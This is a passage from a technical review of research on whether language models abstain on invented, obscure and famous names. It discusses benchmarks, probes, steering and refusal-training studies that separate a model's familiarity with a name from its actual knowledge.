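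Steering Qwen along a refusal direction in its last layers made it begin nearly every answer like a refusal, typically with "As". Only about a third of these answers were actual refusals, so a measure based on the first word would have greatly overstated the effect of steering on this model. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals equally often. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control whether the model starts to answer, without affecting what it can recall. Gemma 2's familiarity features, by contrast, act earlier and change how much the model attends to the name.

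Kazei found a more promising signal in a separate test of whether probes could predict correct answers. Llama's probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common outcome when Kazei used it on a different set of questions without retraining. The advantage collapsed for Qwen and Gemma. Llama's result, like R-Tuning's transfer between tasks, is evidence that the signal isn't a narrow cue, but it could still be familiarity. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent in the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma. Three models are too few to tell whether that training produced the difference.

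## Do models abstain on invented and obscure names?

Researchers can test abstention on invented names without an answer key, because any location a model gives for a made-up festival is wrong. But an invented name is also unfamiliar to every model, so a model that declines may have detected that it has no answer, or it may only have failed to recognise the name. The table compares an ideal model that tracks its errors with one that relies only on familiarity.

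| Question about | Model that tracks its errors | Model that goes by familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| An invented name | Declines | Declines |
| An obscure real name, fact not known | Declines | Declines |
| An obscure real name, fact known | Answers | Declines |
| A familiar name, fact not known | Declines | Answers |

Passing a test of invented names is therefore little evidence that abstention tracks what a model knows, even when the score is as high as the 99% that R-Tuning reached on one such set. Failing is more informative, because if a model describes a festival that doesn't exist, something other than knowledge has led it to answer. The name may resemble those of real festivals, or the question may assume the festival exists.

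### Building 62,411 names for nothing

To build *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names from 17 categories. For medical, scientific and legal terms, they replaced half the words in a real term with blended words. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". For events, creative works and places, they joined a common pattern to a rarer word or phrase from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched for each result in Dolma, a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, using four styles of capitalization, and kept only names without an exact match. This left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names of particular things.

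A phrase missing from Dolma can still mean something. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis", which a reader could sensibly take to mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. Jung and Gonen treat any information about an invented concept as a hallucination, which is too strict for phrases like this one.

Other invented names may sound odd enough to be recognized as fake. Two people rated a sample of names on a five-point scale for how specific they sounded. Invented names of events, works and places averaged 2.64, while rare real ones averaged 3.62. A model could decline a question about the "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital" because of its clumsy wording alone.

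Some studies control the wording more tightly. The paired questions in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* differ only in whether the name is real or fictional. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026), a study of what models' activations reveal about unknown names, searches for names absent from a model's training data and matches them to real names with similar surface properties. These designs make it harder for a model to succeed by detecting strange wording, but the answer is still always missing when the name is unfamiliar.

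### Four questions about the same names

Jung and Gonen asked six small chat models whether each thing exists, what it means, when it happened or emerged, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response was an abstention, and a reply that the thing doesn't exist counted as one. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that were not abstentions. The rates below are percentages, with the 17 categories weighted equally.

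| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| All six | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 25.1 |

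The models were about twice as likely to hallucinate when asked what a thing means as when asked whether it exists. Both questions used the same names, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference. Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when the question presupposes that the thing exists. Part of the gap may also come from phrases like "levamisole dermatitis", whose meaning a model can work out from the words.

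Presupposition doesn't fully explain these results. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 10% of the invented things as real but gave a date for only 1.4% of them, even though asking for a date presupposes that there is one. Asking for a precise date may itself prompt the model to decline.

The gap was much wider in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which Jung and Gonen tested on a sample of about 1,000 invented terms. With its reasoning effort set to low, the model accepted only 4% of the terms as real when asked directly, but it answered 73% of the time when asked where a term came from or where people use it. Larger proprietary models had similar gaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 3% of the terms as real but explained the meaning of 35%.

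Differences between models were larger still. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated ten times as often as Llama 3.1 8B, and over four times as often as Gemma 2 9B, an earlier model from the same family. Size doesn't explain these differences. Llama 3 70B gave a meaning for 51% of the sampled terms and Llama 3 8B for 26%, while Qwen3 models improved up to 14 billion parameters but got worse at 32 billion. The larger models' later training may have connected unfamiliarity to refusal less strongly, as in the Bielik models, which represented familiarity clearly but almost never refused. This seems likelier than the larger models being worse at recognising that a name was new.

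Even an abstention can contain false information. Jung and Gonen read 64 of the abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Eleven of those 23 included something false or nonexistent.

### Do invented names stand in for rare ones?

Jung and Gonen also asked models these questions about real concepts, both common ones with at least 500 matches in Dolma and rare ones with at most 15. Most models abstained far more often on invented concepts than on common ones, so they weren't refusing everything. The best abstainers also declined more of the common ones, but in many of those refusals the model accepted that the concept was real and said that the question didn't apply to it, for example because the concept has no particular date or place. Such a reply can be correct, so the comparison probably exaggerates how over-cautious the best abstainers were.

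Jung and Gonen then compared abstention rates across 64 settings, one for each combination of eight models, four questions and two sets of concepts. The rates for invented concepts correlated more strongly with those for rare real concepts (0.755) than with those for common ones (0.322). They conclude that invented concepts can be used as a proxy for rare ones, which are harder to test because reliable answers are often unavailable.

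We would expect this pattern whether abstention depended on familiarity or tracked the model's errors. Rare and invented names are both unfamiliar, and a model would also know little about the rare concepts and nothing about the invented ones. The correlation could also come largely from differences in how cautious the models are in general. Gemma 3 answers almost anything, while Llama 3.1 8B declines readily, and such differences would raise the correlation whatever each model was responding to. The correlation with common concepts may be weaker partly because models seldom decline questions about them, which leaves less variation to correlate.

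Correlation also ignores differences in level. Suppose three models decline 30%, 60% and 90% of questions about invented things, and 10%, 40% and 70% of questions about rare real things. The correlation is 1, even though every model answers more often about the rare things. To tell whether abstention tracks familiarity or knowledge, researchers would need to know which rare concepts each model could answer questions about, and whether it answered those and declined the others. Jung and Gonen counted only abstentions, so their comparison can't distinguish the two.

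### Why an obscure name can be harder than an invented one

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran a short experiment comparing how several large models handle invented and obscure items. They asked about invented artworks and research papers, and about real works by lesser-known artists shown in local galleries and real papers with fewer than 50 citations. There were 50 questions of each kind, built from the same templates. In both fields, the models abstained more often on the invented items and struggled with the obscure ones.

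Fan and colleagues suggest that this happens because an obscure item leaves some traces in the training data, while an invented one leaves no consistent traces. They say these traces put the model in a "dangerous middle zone", where guessing makes sense because the guess might be right.

The pattern that Fan and colleagues found could also come from a model that tracks its chances of being right well but sets its threshold for answering too low. Suppose training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 3% chance of being right then does better by guessing, while on an invented item its chance is zero and it loses nothing by abstaining. Such training could teach the model to answer whenever its chance is above zero.

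On the other reading, the traces make the title slightly familiar, and this familiarity suppresses refusal whether or not the model knows the answer. Something similar happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. To distinguish the two readings, researchers could ask the model several questions about the same obscure artwork, some of which it is more likely to answer correctly than others. If only familiarity mattered, the model would abstain about equally often on all of them.

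The invented titles may also have sounded artificial, since using the same templates doesn't make the titles themselves alike. *HalluLens* (2025), an earlier benchmark, creates names in two ways, which could differ in how artificial the results sound. It mixes real names of animals, plants and bacteria from a database of more than 145,000 records, and asks language models to make up names for businesses, events and products. It then measures how often a model fails to abstain. Fan and colleagues interpret its results as showing that models know enough to identify things that don't exist. The *PhantomBench* results make that hard to accept as a general rule, at least for smaller models and for questions that presuppose the thing exists.

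Whether reasoning before answering helps seems to depend on the model. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. In *PhantomBench*, the reasoning models mostly rejected invented things when asked whether those things exist, but hallucinated more than most of the other models on the remaining questions.

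### Real subjects, from obscure to famous

If models tracked their errors, they would decline questions they can't answer as readily for famous subjects as for obscure ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) provides some evidence. Li and Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 real people and things and told them to reply "unknown" if they didn't recognise the name. Another model graded the answers, counting a name as recognised only if the answer contained a specific, true fact that the question didn't reveal.

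Models got credit for recognizing only about 1% of invented people and products. This figure doesn't show how often they declined to answer, because a fabricated biography also gets no credit.

A further test measured both recognition and refusal on 258 news events from 2021 to 2023. Li and Shi ranked the events by how many people viewed their Wikipedia articles in the first year. For the least-viewed tenth, the models showed recognition in 61% of responses and refused in 12%. For the most-viewed tenth, they showed recognition in 95% and refused in 1%.

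Refusals would fall this way whether they tracked familiarity or knowledge, because models' knowledge also increases with an event's fame. Responses that did not show recognition, meaning they contained nothing specific and true about the event, are more informative. They made up about 37% of responses for the three least-viewed tenths of events, and nearly a third of them were refusals. For the three most-viewed tenths, they made up about 7%, and only about 15% of them were refusals. Among responses without recognition, refusals were therefore about half as common when the event was famous.

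Reliance on familiarity would produce this result. The evidence is only suggestive, because the refusal rates for famous events are so low that rounding affects the comparison. Even with the most unfavorable rounding, the share for famous events would be about 22%, still below the share for obscure ones. Some of the unrecognised responses may also have been true but vague, in which case the model had less reason to refuse.

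Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, tested 25 models on randomly chosen entries from Wikidata. Each question asked for an overview of a subject, including three particular facts. Models declined between 0.3% (GPT-4.1) and 56% (GPT-OSS 20B) of the questions. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half, while Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 2%. Since all the models got questions drawn in the same way, obscurity can't explain a spread this wide.

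Comparing pairs of models gives a rough idea of what the extra refusals achieved. GPT-4.1 Mini almost never declined, and described the right subject in 78% of its responses and something else in 22%. GPT-5 Mini declined in 50%, described the right subject in 46% and described something else in 4%. If both models could have described the same number of subjects, GPT-5 Mini's refusals removed about 82% of the wrong descriptions but also 40% of the right ones, a selectivity of about 42 points. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 2 9B gives a result more favorable to refusal. Both described the right subject 39% of the time, but Llama declined 31% of the time and was wrong 30% of the time, while Gemma declined 3% of the time and was wrong 59% of the time. These comparisons are only illustrative because the models are different.

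GPT-OSS 20B declined 56% of these questions about real subjects. In *PhantomBench*, it ran with low reasoning effort and declined only 38% of the time when asked what invented events, works and places were. The two studies used different prompts, subjects and possibly reasoning settings. Still, if the model's refusals depended only on unfamiliarity, it should have declined the invented names more often, so something about the questions or settings must also have mattered.

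*KGHaluBench* also separates recognising a subject from knowing facts about it. The five smallest models described the wrong subject in 55% of the responses they attempted, compared with 13% for the ten proprietary models. But when the proprietary models described the right subject, 29% of the requested facts were still wrong or missing. Robertson and colleagues conclude that larger models identify the subject well but still struggle to retain precise details. There are therefore more subjects that a larger model recognises well enough to attempt an answer but doesn't know well enough to answer correctly.

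### Do frontier models recognise what they don't recognise?

In another experiment, Li and Shi showed three frontier models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) two names at a time, each with a short description, and asked which one they knew more about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or neither. In 684 comparisons between an invented name and one that the model had shown it knew, a model chose the invented name only once. When both names were invented, the models answered "neither" at least 95% of the time.

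These models were therefore much better at rejecting invented names than the small models in *PhantomBench*, although their task was also easier because it offered "neither" as an answer and didn't ask the model to describe anything. GPT-OSS 20B was also good at rejecting invented terms when asked directly, but it then answered most of the questions about where those terms came from.

For real names, the models' choices mostly followed general fame. Their rankings correlated at 0.72 to 0.76 with the share of the 36 models that knew each name. Among the names a model knew, its ranking was almost unrelated to the scores of its own earlier answers. Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflect a shared impression of fame instead of each model's own knowledge. The weak link with the models' own scores is poor evidence for this, because those scores depended heavily on how detailed the reference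 answer was, and Li and Shi warn against using them to compare depth of knowledge between names.

The most useful comparisons are pairs where the model knew the less famous name but not the more famous one. A model that relied only on fame would choose the more famous name, but the three models did so at most 9% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose the name it knew in 65% of these pairs, while the other two did so in 36% and mostly abstained. There were only 14 to 69 such pairs per model, so the percentages are imprecise, but they suggest that the models had some access to their own recognition of a name. They don't show access to anything beyond recognition, because the models had usually given no specific facts at all earlier about the names they "didn't know".

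Developers' own results tend to be less specific. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions answered from memory, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score. A model would produce this pattern if it became more willing to answer without getting better at choosing what to answer. Anthropic also describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6. Overall results like these can't show whether a model declines more of what it doesn't know or more of what it doesn't recognise.

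### What training changes

Most of these models had been through post-training that combined many kinds of data, so it's hard to say what taught them to abstain. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) controlled the data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no training as an assistant, on 3,468 ordinary conversations. In one version, they first used a method called Recall Rewrite to remove facts that the model didn't already know.

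1. A stronger model splits each training response into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce an answer that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it may write a refusal instead.

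Becker and colleagues tested the result on UnknownBench, which has three parts, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions contain false premises in FalseQA and ask about invented things in NEC. R-Tuning also used both of these sets. The third part, RefuNQ, replaces some of the nouns in real questions with invented concepts. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and precision is the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. Because the two kinds of question are equal in number, recall and precision together also determine the share of answerable questions that the model declines.

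| Test | Training | Recall | Precision | Answerable questions declined | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Ordinary | 56.6% | 83.1% | 12% | 45 |
| FalseQA | Recall Rewrite | 64.1% | 74.0% | 23% | 42 |
| NEC | Ordinary | 43.9% | 79.0% | 12% | 32 |
| NEC | Recall Rewrite | 66.3% | 71.4% | 27% | 40 |
| RefuNQ | Ordinary | 50.7% | 67.7% | 24% | 27 |
| RefuNQ | Recall Rewrite | 79.1% | 62.6% | 47% | 32 |

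Recall rose on all three tests, but precision fell, and much of the change came from the model refusing more often whether or not a question had an answer. On RefuNQ, refusals increased by 28 points for unanswerable questions and by 23 points for answerable ones. Some of the extra refusals on answerable questions may have been justified, since a model with 4 billion parameters may not know the answers.

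Selectivity improved only on the two tests with invented concepts. It fell slightly on FalseQA, where the unanswerable questions are about familiar things such as mice and cats. The differences are small and come from one model, but we would expect this pattern if training made the model more sensitive to unfamiliar names rather than to unanswerable questions in general.

The results on real people were better. When Becker and colleagues asked for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages, the ordinary version declined 4 and the Recall Rewrite version declined 252. True claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, but false claims fell by more than three-quarters, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary version had made things up. So the model mostly declined where it should, though these people would also tend to be the more obscure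 ones.

Another experiment shows that examples of refusal don't teach abstention by themselves. Becker and colleagues trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, using 302 refusals and 1,777 answers for each. The versions differed only in what share of the factual claims in their training answers the base model already knew.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined, out of 500 |
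|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Half | 13 |
| All | 214 |

The answers in the last version contained somewhat more claims on average (16.5, compared with 12.6 in the first), but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. When the training answers contained facts the model couldn't recall, it apparently learned to supply details whether or not it could recall them, and the 302 refusals did almost nothing to counter this. The result fits the mechanism Kang and colleagues proposed, in which a model's default response to unfamiliar questions depends on everything that training pairs with unfamiliar material, including the answers. Two models trained on identical refusals can therefore respond very differently to an unfamiliar name.

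## Do models abstain when the name is familiar but the answer is not known?

Questions about familiar people can show whether abstention depends on knowledge or on familiarity, provided the model doesn't know the answers. The model should decline these questions if abstention depends on knowledge, and answer them if it depends on familiarity. Invented names can't separate the two, because the model neither recognizes the name nor knows the answer, so it should decline either way.

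Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, ran a test of this kind on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They sorted the models' wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject of the question, checked whether internal signals could detect each kind, and then trained the models to refuse the questions that produced them.

### Wrong answers with and without an association

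Their main example is the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The right continuation is Honolulu, but a model may say Chicago because Obama's name and Chicago occur together so often in its training text. This error is an associated hallucination. The same association would produce a correct answer if the prompt asked where Obama taught law. (The paper's example of a correct answer is that he studied in Chicago, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.) A model that says Brenda Johnston was born in Portland produces an unassociated hallucination, because it has little or no information about her and offers a city that would fit almost anyone.

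To sort real errors this way, Cheang and colleagues made 12,293 prompts from Wikidata, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They then took four steps.

1. Let the model complete the prompt, and compare its answer with the true one.
2. Run the prompt again, but block attention from the subject's name, so that information gathered at the name can't reach the point where the answer begins.
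3. Measure how far this shifts the probabilities of the model's possible next tokens.
4. Call a wrong answer associated if the shift is larger than the average shift for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

The measure of the shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2

Here P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M), weighted by P. The divergence is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, and it grows as P and Q overlap less.

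| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but the share depended heavily on how well known the person was. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages.

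| Llama's answers about | Correct | Associated | Unassociated | Associated, as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| The most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

People's questions probably involve famous subjects more often than a random sample from Wikidata does, so associated hallucinations may be more common in ordinary use than in the overall count. But even for the most popular subjects, most of Llama's errors were unassociated, so a familiar name does not guarantee that the model uses anything it has learned about the person.

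### What internal signals can detect

Cheang and colleagues trained probes to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time, training on 1,000 examples of each and testing on 200 of each. They also tried signals that need no access to the model's internal state. These are the AUROCs for Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated vs correct | Associated vs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
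| Probe at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Popularity alone, which anyone can look up, scored within 0.06 of the best probe on unassociated hallucinations. On associated ones, neither popularity nor the model's confidence in its answer did better than guessing. The best probe did, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. On Mistral, the same kind of probe scored 0.63. So the models' activations held a weak signal that some answers about familiar subjects were wrong, which fits the small amount of private knowledge that Ashuach and colleagues found on questions where models disagree.

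The model's internal processing explains much of the pattern. In Llama's middle layers, about the same amount of information flowed from the name to the end of the prompt for associated hallucinations and correct answers, but much less flowed for unassociated hallucinations. Without much information about the person, prompts that share a template have similar internal representations. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between prompts was about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations and about 0.2 for both associated hallucinations and correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is true.

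### Training the models to refuse each kind

If that is right, refusal training should work on unassociated hallucinations and fail on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, each paired with its original answer. They then tested it on 200 new questions of each kind.

The model refused 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had produced associated ones, and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. Its selectivity was therefore about 53 points for unassociated hallucinations and −1.5 points for associated ones. With 200 questions in each group, the uncertainty on the second figure is roughly 9 points either way. The model may have been slightly more likely to refuse questions that had produced associated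 hallucinations than questions it had answered correctly, but the difference could not be close to 53 points.

An ordinary evaluation would have missed this failure. When the refusal rates are weighted by how common each kind of answer was, the model refused about 73% of all the questions it had got wrong, and its overall selectivity was 44 points. If its answers to the remaining questions stayed the same, accuracy on answered questions would rise from 29% to 51%. But associated hallucinations would grow from 16% to 43% of its errors, so more of the remaining errors would concern people the model had learned something about, and its confidence would be of little use in detecting them.

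Cheang and colleagues also trained a separate copy on associated hallucinations instead of unassociated ones. It refused only 33% of new associated hallucinations and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Unassociated hallucinations are much easier to detect, so a model that had learned to refuse when its answer would be wrong should have refused more of them, even without seeing any in training.

Kang and colleagues' account, in which models give a default response to unfamiliar questions, would predict this outcome. Unassociated hallucinations resemble one another inside the model, so one default response can cover most of them. Associated hallucinations are scattered among correct answers, so the model needs information about each fact to refuse them.

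### Does the experiment compare the right questions?

Part of the contrast comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed wrong answers as associated hallucinations if they depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, so we would expect this group to resemble correct answers in other ways too. They acknowledge this for attention, but a separate check shows that the resemblance goes beyond the measure used for sorting. Corrupting the model's activations at the name, or at the last token, disrupted associated hallucinations and correct answers to a similar degree, and unassociated hallucinations much less.

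The comparison group has a more serious problem. All the associated hallucinations lie above the threshold, but many correct answers must lie below it, because the threshold is the average for correct answers. Those lower answers depended less on the subject and may have resembled the unassociated hallucinations that the model was learning to refuse. Suppose half the correct answers lay on each side, and the model refused 10% of those above the threshold and 49% of those below. It would still refuse 29.5% of correct answers overall. But it would refuse 28% of associated hallucinations and only 10% of the correct answers that depended on their subjects as strongly, a selectivity of 18 points. Reporting refusals for correct answers above the threshold would show whether this happened.

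The threshold also makes "associated" a narrower category than "about a familiar subject". Most of the model's errors about the most popular people were unassociated. If the refusal rates were the same at every level of popularity, the model would have refused about 66% of its errors about these people and 29.5% of its correct answers, a selectivity of about 37 points. The real figure may be lower, since unassociated errors about famous people could be harder to recognise than those about unknown ones. Still, the experiment shows that refusal training fails on errors that come from strong associations, but doesn't show that it fails on famous subjects in general.

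The method could also err in the other direction, by counting an error about an unfamiliar person as associated. A model asked for the father of an unknown Italian will probably guess an Italian name, and blocking attention to the subject would remove the clue to nationality. This can't have happened often, because only 1% of the answers about the least popular subjects were associated hallucinations.

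Work on other models suggests that errors about famous subjects are sometimes detectable. Brzezinka tried to separate the famous athletes that each Polish Bielik model described correctly from those it described wrongly. Measures of familiarity had separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but on this task they did no better than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its first token. Agreement among five sampled answers did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87, compared with 0.62 for Llama's associated hallucinations. The test covered only 42 athletes and the results varied a lot between models, but we would expect a higher AUROC than Llama's if many errors about famous people are unassociated.

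However, a detectable signal doesn't ensure that a model refuses. The Bielik models almost never refused. In Kazei's study, Qwen3-1.7B got 54 of 143 questions about well-known facts wrong and refused none of them. Neither study trained its models to abstain, so these results are a baseline for abstention training.

### Could training have used the signal better?

The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 implies that a model could have avoided refusing associated hallucinations and correct answers equally often. At its middle setting, the probe flagged 60% of Llama's associated hallucinations and 32% of its correct answers, a selectivity of 28 points. At its strictest setting, it flagged 43% and 23%. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations had no examples to teach it to tell associated hallucinations from correct answers. The copy trained on associated hallucinations had such examples but still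 refused only a third of associated hallucinations.

Cheang and colleagues trained the models lightly, making one pass through the 2,000 examples with QLoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. This was enough to teach the model to refuse unassociated hallucinations, but a weak signal usually takes more data to learn than a strong one. The models were base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that completed a sentence without any reasoning. A larger training set, or reinforcement learning that rewarded abstaining, might have brought the refusals closer to the probe's performance.

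Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a similar gap between signal and behavior in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, yet it favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. They traced how parts of each model contributed to this difference and found that earlier layers built up a push toward answering, which later parts often corrected too weakly.

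A small classifier using the activations of those parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. So a model can abstain poorly because it lacks a signal or because it uses one badly. However, Nguyen and colleagues used questions that have no definite answer or that come with a text too incomplete to answer them. Their classifier may have detected signs that a question is unanswerable, which would not help with a question that has an answer, such as where Obama was born.

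Even if the model used the probe's signal perfectly, it would still make large errors. Its selectivity on associated hallucinations would be 28 points, about half of what the refusal training achieved on unassociated ones, and it would lose about a third of its correct answers.

### Facts a model holds but fails to recall

So far "the answer is not known" has meant that the model gave a wrong answer, but the model may still have stored the right one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), separates missing facts from facts that a model stores but can't retrieve. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the original passage, cut off just before the answer. It counted as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the subject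 instead of the object. For example, one fact was that the band Oasis first performed at the Boardwalk club. A model may produce this fact when asked about Oasis but not when asked about the club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. Fame made little difference to whether Gemini 3 Pro had stored a fact, but a large difference to whether it could recall it.

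| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | about 83% | about 96% |

The standard for recall is strict, and a model misses it by failing one question out of four. Even so, when a frontier model gets a question about a famous subject wrong, it has usually stored the fact. Abstention based on whether a fact is stored would therefore let the model answer when it can't recall the fact. Reasoning may be a better response than refusing, since it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the reasoning-trained models couldn't recall directly, but at most a fifth of the facts they hadn't stored.

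Cheang and colleagues asked each question once, in one wording, so some of their associated hallucinations may have been failures of recall. That would help explain the weak signal. If the model has stored both Honolulu and Chicago as cities connected with Obama, its activations will reflect relevant knowledge whichever city it names.

### Confident errors despite knowledge

A model can also be confident in a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then put a short text in front of each question. One version was a child's request for help with a school project, and the other was a story about two students taking a test. With these texts added, the model got some of the questions wrong. The researchers measured its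 confidence in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they used the threshold that best separated errors from correct answers to decide which errors were confident.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold. Confident errors were about as common in Gemma 2 27B as in the 9B version. They were also not random. For Llama on TriviaQA, the sets found under the two opening texts overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors.

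The story about the students includes the advice that guessing is better than not answering, so it is a poor test of abstention. The child's request contains no such advice, and it also produced confident errors. A model that abstained whenever its confidence was low would still answer these questions incorrectly, even though it had the right answers.

A follow-up, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues' *HACK* (2025), used steering to check that the models had stored these answers. Steering can only bring out a fact that a model has stored, so it should correct more errors when the fact is there. It corrected up to 22% of errors on questions that a model normally answered correctly, and fewer than 8% on questions it consistently got wrong. Methods for reducing hallucination that worked well on average did disproportionately badly on the confident errors. Probes trained for those errors improved on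 the general methods by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

### Planting an association

In ordinary models, famous subjects differ from obscure ones in many ways, so it is hard to prove that associations prevent refusal. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created the associations themselves. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, a birth city, a university and three other attributes, and trained small models on the profiles of half of them. With probability ρ, a person had the attribute assigned to their surname, and otherwise a random one, so a higher ρ made surnames better predictors of attributes. The researchers then trained the models to say "I don't know" about people absent from the data, and tested them on other unseen people whose names followed the same distribution.

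As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unseen people. Models with a billion parameters were no more resistant to this effect than those with 100 million. Because none of the people had appeared in training, familiarity with the person stayed constant and only the strength of the association changed. This is good causal evidence that an association can suppress a trained refusal.

It is weaker evidence that the refusals failed to track errors. When ρ is 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right about nine times in ten for any attribute tied to it, so a model that answers more often as ρ rises could be responding sensibly to better odds. But the models also became less accurate about the people in their training data. Better odds should not have caused that, so the association seems to have interfered with recall too.

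Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in existing models by measuring how often the things named in a SimpleQA question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 and three other models tended to be more confident and to repeat the same answer more often when this overlap was greater. For GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 30B, methods for detecting errors became less accurate as the overlap grew, and most were barely better than guessing where it was greatest. The rise in confidence could be partly justified if answers with more overlap are more often right, but the decline in detection is harder to explain that way.

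### Larger models and reasoning

Several 2026 studies show that familiar associations still cause errors in frontier models, though none of these experiments repeats Cheang and colleagues' refusal training on such a model. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein but add that the person did not formulate special relativity. In the version that supplied only the two names, the models chose the wrong one 2.5% to 37% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Models still made many errors when they could state the relevant facts correctly if asked separately.

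The models had to choose one scientist, so this test doesn't measure abstention. But it shows that a model can have every fact it needs, recognise both names and still answer wrongly by following the stronger association. Asking the model separately whether it knows those facts would get a yes, and so wouldn't reveal the error.

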